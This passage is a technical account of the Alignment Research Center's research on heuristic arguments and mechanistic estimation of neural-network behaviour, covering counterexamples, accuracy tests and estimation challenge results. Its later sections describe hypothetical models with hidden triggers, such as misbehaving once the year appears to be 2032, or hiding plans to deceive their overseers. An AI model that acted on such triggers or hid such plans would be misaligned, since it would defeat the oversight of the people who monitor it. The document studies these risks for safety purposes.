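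The premise is true, and the same rule handled evenness correctly. Someone can correct the estimate by adding a second argument that lists the real primes up to 100. The either-or property then carries no information, and the probability returns to one in 100,000. But the first person can respond with another either-or property that uses the primes from 100 to 200, and the exchange can continue. For a finite range, it ends when somebody points to 10,007 and 10,009, but for a claim about infinitely many numbers, there may be no example that settles the question.

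A mathematician would reject the either-or property as contrived, and Tao's appeal to obvious reasons allows this. A program would need an explicit rule for identifying contrived properties, perhaps one that penalizes arguments for the coincidences they rely on. Christiano and colleagues concede that existing formalizations of heuristic arguments mostly need unformalized judgement. They believe that any existing estimator precise enough to run without such judgement would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

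### Selected arguments

The sceptic has another case that needs no contrived properties. Each argument is a correct calculation of one term in a sum, and the only trick is choosing which terms to calculate.

Suppose a sum has 100 terms, 60 of them +1 and 40 −1, and the estimator's default for each term is 0. The true sum is 20. Someone who calculates only the negative terms brings the estimate to −40. Calculating the other 60 would correct it, but nobody can calculate all the remaining terms when the sum has 2²⁵⁶ of them.

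One might hope that enough good arguments would eventually fix the estimate in place. Christiano and colleagues show in an appendix that this can fail. Consider the infinite sum

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + ...

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no pattern. For random signs the variance of X is about 3.6, so X is almost certainly finite and usually lies within a few units of 0. But the positive terms on their own have an infinite sum, and so do the negative ones. Someone who calculates only the positive terms among the first million brings the estimate to about 149. An opponent can then bring it below −149 with enough negative terms, and neither of them ever runs out.

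Perhaps the two sides should take turns, so that each can answer the other's selection. Debate doesn't solve the problem either. Let f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages 0. One debater wants a high estimate and reveals the terms where f is 2, starting with the largest. The other wants a low estimate and reveals the terms where f is −1. The i-th term with f = 2 is near position 3i, and the i-th with f = −1 is near position 3i/2. After k turns each, the estimate is about

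Σ 2/(3i)^(2/3) − Σ 1/(3i/2)^(2/3) ≈ 0.2 × Σ 1/i^(2/3), for i from 1 to k

which grows without limit. After a million turns each it is about 59, for a quantity that is typically within 3 of zero. Both debaters reveal only true values and have equal time. The high side wins because each of its arguments moves the estimate further.

Knowing that the answer lies in a limited range doesn't help either. In the random-signs example, let Y be the final value of X, with any total above 1 counted as 1 and any total below −1 counted as −1. About 150,000 well-chosen negative terms add up to −100. The remaining terms are very unlikely to make up that difference, so the estimator should now put Y close to −1. To move the estimate close to +1, an opponent needs about 1.2 million positive terms, which add up to 200. Each reversal takes more terms than the last, but another is always possible, whatever the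 true value of Y.

These failures also limit what a test of soundness can show. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if any argument that makes a true statement look impossible has an answer that makes the statement plausible again. An estimator that always follows the longest argument is sound in this sense, because the other side can always write a longer one, but it would also accept almost anything.

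### The authors' reply

Christiano and colleagues accept that selected arguments can make estimates systematically wrong, but they reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. When somebody did, a reasoner should take the selection into account. For instance, if we know that an advocate picked the strongest available argument for a high value, the absence of a stronger one is evidence for a low value. An estimator that receives only a set of arguments can't make this inference because it has no information about who chose them.

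They also think the trouble is confined to "poorly behaved" quantities, and that a large revision to most estimates they care about would be a surprise. One of their examples is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent random strings, there is about a 63% chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. Checking a single input changes that probability by about 2⁻²⁵⁶. An argument that changed it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking.

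The SHA-256 example points to a limit on selection, because an adversary can only present arguments it can find. An input with an all-zero output would settle the question, but nobody knows how to find one. By contrast, finding a term with the desired sign in the infinite sum takes about two attempts.

For ordinary averages, the damage from selecting values is also limited. In the Liouville example, a million calculated values can move the estimated average by at most a million divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.001, however carefully someone selects them. That is about the typical error of a random sample of a million values, so selection can make the mechanistic estimate about as bad as sampling, but not much worse. This error is about 30 times the size we would expect the true average to have if the signs were random.

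The protection weakens when a few terms carry much more weight than the rest, or when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some condition like the one about cancellation separates well-behaved quantities from the others. For infinite sums, the condition is that the sum stays finite when every term is made positive. Nobody has found the equivalent for heuristic estimates in general, and Christiano and colleagues call it disappointing that a proven bound on the answer isn't enough. Until someone does, "poorly behaved" mostly describes the cases already known to fail. The term also doesn't cover the either-or property, which gave a false answer about a finite range of ordinary numbers.

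ARC's intended use may make it hard to guarantee that nobody selects the arguments. In its overview, ARC proposes training a network to lower the estimated chance that the network causes a catastrophe. Such training could favour weights for which the advice makes the estimate too low, even if nobody intends it. ARC says it wants an estimator that is robust to adversaries, and hopes that its record of training will leave nothing out of the advice.

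Christiano and colleagues say success would require a convincing informal argument, such as the one for twin primes, to have a formal version that keeps the estimate near the right value whatever other arguments anyone adds, including misleading ones. An estimator that met this standard over a wide range of problems would answer the sceptic, because choosing the variables would no longer let someone choose the result. They regard the standard as difficult to meet even within number theory. If subtler selection prevented convergence for arbitrary quantities, they write, the goal would be impossible and the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in question.

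## Tests that could decide between choices of variables

If arguments may use any variables, an estimator needs a way to choose between them. Comparing the resulting estimates with the true value would rank the choices, but an estimator is most useful when nobody can calculate that value. ARC has therefore looked for requirements that a bad estimator would fail even when the answer is unknown, and has also tried estimators on problems small enough to check.

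### Unpredictable errors

Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that a heuristic estimator should likewise be unable to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π, the simplest form of this requirement is

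G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

The inner expression is the estimator's error. When the estimator uses the same argument to estimate that error, it must return zero.

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth digit of √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all twenty digits the estimate equals the true sum, 78. At the start, the estimator should have no reason to expect the first digit to move the estimate up rather than down. A stronger version of the requirement, iterated estimation, expresses this for any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ within it:

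G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The name comes from the law of iterated expectations, the matching rule for ordinary averages.

Neither formula excludes any choice of variables. Because estimates add up, the first formula holds whenever the estimator's estimate of its own output equals that output. A programmer could add a special rule to guarantee this, which Christiano and colleagues call satisfying the property "by fiat". In the three-input circuit, presuming independence gave 30/64 for one wiring and the true value, 16/64, for another. With the special rule, estimators based on either wiring would estimate their own error as zero. The formulas also involve the estimator's own code, so they reveal little about what it should return for a simple problem.

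Christiano and colleagues then replaced the estimator's estimate of its own error with the actual average error over a distribution of problems. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f)X is zero. When X is the constant 1, this means the errors average to zero. When X is f itself, it means multiplying f by a constant can't improve it.

This version can reject a choice of variables. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Each term uses one entry from every row and every column, and there are three natural ways to presume that the selections are independent:

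| Selections presumed independent | Estimate of the permanent |
|---|---|
| The column used in each row | 3 × 7 / 2 = 10.5 |
| The row used in each column | 4 × 6 / 2 = 12 |
| All rows and all columns | 10² / 8 = 12.5 |

Christiano and colleagues test these estimators on matrices whose entries are independent standard normals. The row and column estimators are both accurate with respect to 1 and to themselves. The third estimator fails because, for a 2 × 2 matrix, it is a square divided by 8, so it is never negative and averages 1/2, while the permanent averages 0. The test can't rank the row estimator against the column estimator, because exchanging a matrix's rows and columns gives an equally likely matrix with the same permanent.

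Linear regression can merge the three estimates into one that is accurate with respect to all of them. For 2 × 2 matrices, it adds the row and column estimates, subtracts the third and adds 1/2, which gives 10.5 for the matrix above. But the merged estimate can be negative even when no entry is. If one entry is 4 and the others are 0, the permanent is 0 and the merged estimate is −1.5. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third gives 10.08 for the first matrix and 0 for the second. This method, which also merged the two estimates for Hamiltonian cycles, is closer to the permanent for both matrices but fails the accuracy test.

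Exact merging can also be too hard to compute. The average product of 20 jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero is a sum over the 654,729,075 ways to pair them. Suppose two arguments each add up 100 of these terms. If the covariances are random, regression gives each partial sum a weight of 1 if they share no terms, 2/3 if they share 50, and 1/2 if they are identical. Arguments can describe huge sets of pairings compactly, and Christiano and colleagues prove that computing the overlap between two such sets is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle.

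They reject accuracy as a general standard, partly because the distribution of problems seems arbitrary. A different estimator might pass the test if random matrices were defined differently, just as the answer to Bertrand's problem depends on how a random chord is defined. They still think errors should be unpredictable, but have no formal version of this requirement that satisfies them.

### Counting surprise

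*AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center's collection of small trained networks, comes with a test that judges the explanation as well as the estimate. The test, called surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An outcome with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess of a fair coin flip has 1 bit. The test adds the surprise in the checks an explanation relies on to the surprise that remains in the true answer given the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

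This test penalises the either-or property that made twin primes between 10,000 and 11,000 look almost impossible. In Cramér's model, a random set has that property with probability about one in 100,000, so relying on it adds about 17 bits to the total. Given the property, the probability of any twin primes in the range is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the actual pair 10,007 and 10,009 adds another 60 bits. Without the property, such pairs are likely in the model, and the total is close to zero.

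We could calculate the 60 bits only because we knew about the pair. If nobody had found one, we would have counted 17 bits for the argument and 17 bits of surprise removed, so the argument would have gained nothing but would not have been refuted. Christiano and colleagues likewise don't expect surprise accounting to stop selected arguments from misleading an estimator. They think it could help a search favour short arguments over long partial calculations.

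The smallest AlgZoo network that ARC works through has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two random numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC also hand-built a version that is never wrong. After the second number, its hidden neurons hold max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and max(x₀ − x₁, 0), and its scores for the two positions are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The neurons would be poor variables for a default estimate, because the single variable x₁ − x₀ determines both. Each is positive half the time, so an estimate that presumes independence would have both positive on a quarter of inputs, but they are never both positive.

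The trained network only approximates this design. ARC divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, on each of which the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. Explaining the network's accuracy takes these checks:

| What the explanation checks | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
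| Which coefficient is larger in four of the wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 in the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The mismatch of one part in 2,048 gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000. That agrees with the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training needed, since the last two checks probably required training to make the coefficients nearly equal.

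Checking every region fails for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would use more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights and 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its 16 hidden neurons have fairly clear roles. One approximately holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, another records how much the latest number raised that maximum, and others hold maxima that may leave out one earlier number. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

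Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to parts of its own design. It also hasn't worked out how the approximation errors for the first five neurons combine. ARC therefore has no mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says producing one would be a major research breakthrough. A lucky guess of 95% wouldn't count, because ARC asks for a method that works on average over many noisy copies of the network.

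### The matching sampling principle

ARC now mostly compares the squared error of an estimate with the computation it took. This comparison doesn't require counting the bits in an explanation, and random sampling serves as the baseline. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, if it has suitable advice.

In ARC's formal version, a network M with weights θ receives two inputs: a context c, which sets the question, and a random input x. For every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every θ some advice π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For any error level ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

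E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The right-hand side is the average squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.

The test includes a context because advice about a single average could simply be the answer. With many possible contexts, the same limited advice has to help with questions that nobody selected in advance, and it is harder to benefit from variables designed to produce one particular number.

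ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimate must follow from the structure of the computation, and avoiding random samples is a good sign that it does. The estimator may still run the network. Suppose only the first ten of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. Given advice that identifies which bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 settings. This is mechanistic because the advice gives a reason why those runs cover every other input.

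With time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half of the settings and assumes 50% for the rest. Its squared error is then only somewhat smaller than sampling's. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general, though it expects a much larger advantage when a network has a lot of structure.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture by ARC, along with a disproof. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has finite cumulative squared error, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over random sampling. Random sampling has infinite cumulative squared error, because its squared error with m samples is proportional to 1/m and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators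 with finite cumulative squared error for three problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match random sampling, remains open.

In the version of the principle for trained networks, a second program monitors training and outputs the advice, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC made its first serious attempt at such a case with the two-layer network whose second layer is trained. The advice there consists of polynomial coefficients, which fit within the length limit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples to be matched. ARC had no complete solution in 2025, and even a complete one might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complex. It also would not cover networks in which training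 changes both layers.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Estimation methods can be compared directly on random networks, because anyone can generate the networks and measure their average outputs with enough samples. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks by any method, including sampling. ARC's own algorithms for wide networks were mechanistic, and it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic too, though it acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows.

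The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget in both phases was enough to run about 65,000 inputs through each network, but the ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error of cumulant propagation grows as (L/n)ᴷ, tracking cumulants up to the third order should give a squared error about 500 times smaller in the second phase.

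Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote in the same thread that winners would be announced on 15 November. The first-phase scores below come from public test networks and are not final, because AIcrowd was still re-evaluating first-phase entries on private networks when the second phase opened.

The entry *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) reports a very regular error in a mechanistic estimate. The method, covariance propagation, treats each layer's values as jointly Gaussian. Its estimates of the final activations were about 0.8% too high. The best correction factor averaged 0.9916 over 100 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A factor fitted to 80 of the networks cut the squared error on the other 20 to about a third.

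The bias builds up with depth. The best correction factor is 1.000 after the first layer, where the Gaussian assumption is exact, and falls to about 0.992 in the later layers. This factor also depends on the network's width. In a test on 12 networks, ARC's own code for propagating third-order cumulants took about 500 times as much computation as covariance propagation. Its average squared error was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation with the single correction factor.

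The correction improves the estimate without explaining the error. pscamillo fitted the factor to measured averages and could not derive it from the weights, so that step is not mechanistic by the standard of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants, although a contest judged only on accuracy would reward such methods.

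Sampling did even better. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi combined a similar set of directions with a mechanistic estimate for the first nine layers. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every activation, so Team Puffi could average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction.

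| First-phase method | Public score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation with a correction factor (pscamillo) | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ordinary sampling (the reference) | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Spread directions with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ |

The score is roughly the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. Team Puffi compared its mechanistic estimate for layer nine with the average from its sampled directions, and used the difference to correct the final layer. This correction cut the squared error by about 18% (95% interval: 8% to 26%) on 50 networks the team generated itself. The mechanistic estimate helped, but most of the accuracy came from the choice of directions.

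These write-ups may not represent the whole field. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the participant's own. Nearly all of those 864 had no published description. The entries described here show that tracking low-order cumulants of neurons does worse than good sampling in networks this deep and narrow. They don't compare neurons with rotated coordinates or learned features, so they leave open whether other variables would do better.

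### Rare events with a shared cause

Two choices of variables can give the same estimates of ordinary averages but very different estimates of a rare event's probability. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when ten internal checks all pass, and each check passes on 1% of inputs. If the checks are independent, they all pass with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a single cause makes all ten pass together, the probability is 0.01.

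A critic of ARC's plan objected in 2024 that a capable AI system would often have checks with a shared cause. For example, a system might intend to misbehave once someone has factored a particular very large number, and might run several checks to confirm the news. If the news is true, all the checks pass together. More generally, when a network combines many pieces of evidence for one fact, an estimator that treats the pieces as independent will be wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with their number.

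Measuring how often pairs of checks pass together helps only if the shared cause appears in the sample. In each row below, a single check passes on about 1% of inputs:

| How the checks are related | Two given checks pass | All ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A cause present on 0.1% of inputs makes each check pass 90% of the time | 0.0009 | 0.00035 |
| A cause present on one input in a billion makes every check pass | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ |
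| One cause determines all ten | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 65,536 inputs and a cause present on 0.1% of them, two given checks would pass together about 59 times instead of the 7 expected from independence, so the link would be easy to find. With a cause present on one input in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹¹, but the sample would almost certainly look as if the checks were independent, so an estimator could find the link only in the structure of the network.

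An estimator can also overestimate risk. A model might write fictional instructions for a weapon in a story but never give real ones. An estimator that presumes "gives instructions" and "the instructions work" are independent would predict a catastrophe that the model always avoids. To estimate the risk correctly, it needs a variable that distinguishes fiction from fact, and drawing that distinction may take as much understanding as the model has.

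Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers can't write convincing news from 2032, but they can randomise details such as the president's name. If three neurons each check one of these details, the estimator might detect from the weights that the model would misbehave if all three fired, even though no test input makes them fire together. When testers randomise the details separately, the neurons may fire almost independently, and multiplying their probabilities is reasonable. In real documents from 2032, all of the details would be right at once. Whether the estimate is 10⁻²⁰ or 0.01 therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the network. A rough estimate may serve Hilton's purpose, as long as it is high enough for training to select against the hidden behaviour.

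The critic who raised the shared-cause objection conceded that it doesn't prove the plan impossible, because training is also purely algorithmic yet builds this understanding into the network. An ARC researcher replied that the aim was to track the correlations that training had selected and treat the rest as random. The researcher agreed that the whole plan was unlikely to work as hoped, and was open to learning some of the structure from data.

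### Finding the explanation

Even if an explanation of the shared cause exists, someone has to find it, and in 2025 a former ARC researcher argued that ARC's plan was likely to fail at this step. ARC wanted a program to search for explanations while a network trains, but a program with limited computing power has to accept some patterns without explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, so the program should accept that pattern. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", it would miss the deception it was meant to find.

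The search could also produce explanations that go beyond what the model has learned. A model might represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety.

Michael Winer, an ARC researcher giving a personal view, wrote in June 2026 that earlier public discussions of ARC's research, including this critique, left out much of what ARC now considers central. In a 2026 reply to the critique, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC no longer divides a network's computations into those that need explaining and those that don't. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC wants advice made up of about a trillion numbers that help answer typical questions about the network, and it leaves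 unstructured details for the estimator to compute. A question that takes n bits to specify may need about n more bits of advice. Asking for the probability of one particular catastrophe could be such a question, so general advice might not be enough to estimate it.

ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data a network receives, and it prefers simple ones. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The critic had argued that a preference for simplicity would not be enough, because a hidden plan to deceive may contribute nothing to a model's ordinary performance. A search could therefore find a good description of that performance without explaining the plan.

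Purely computational settings would test ARC's answer most clearly, because they contain no facts about the outside world. For a chess-playing network and a fixed opponent, ARC says an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. If the estimator can't, ARC could not attribute the failure to unexplained patterns in the data.
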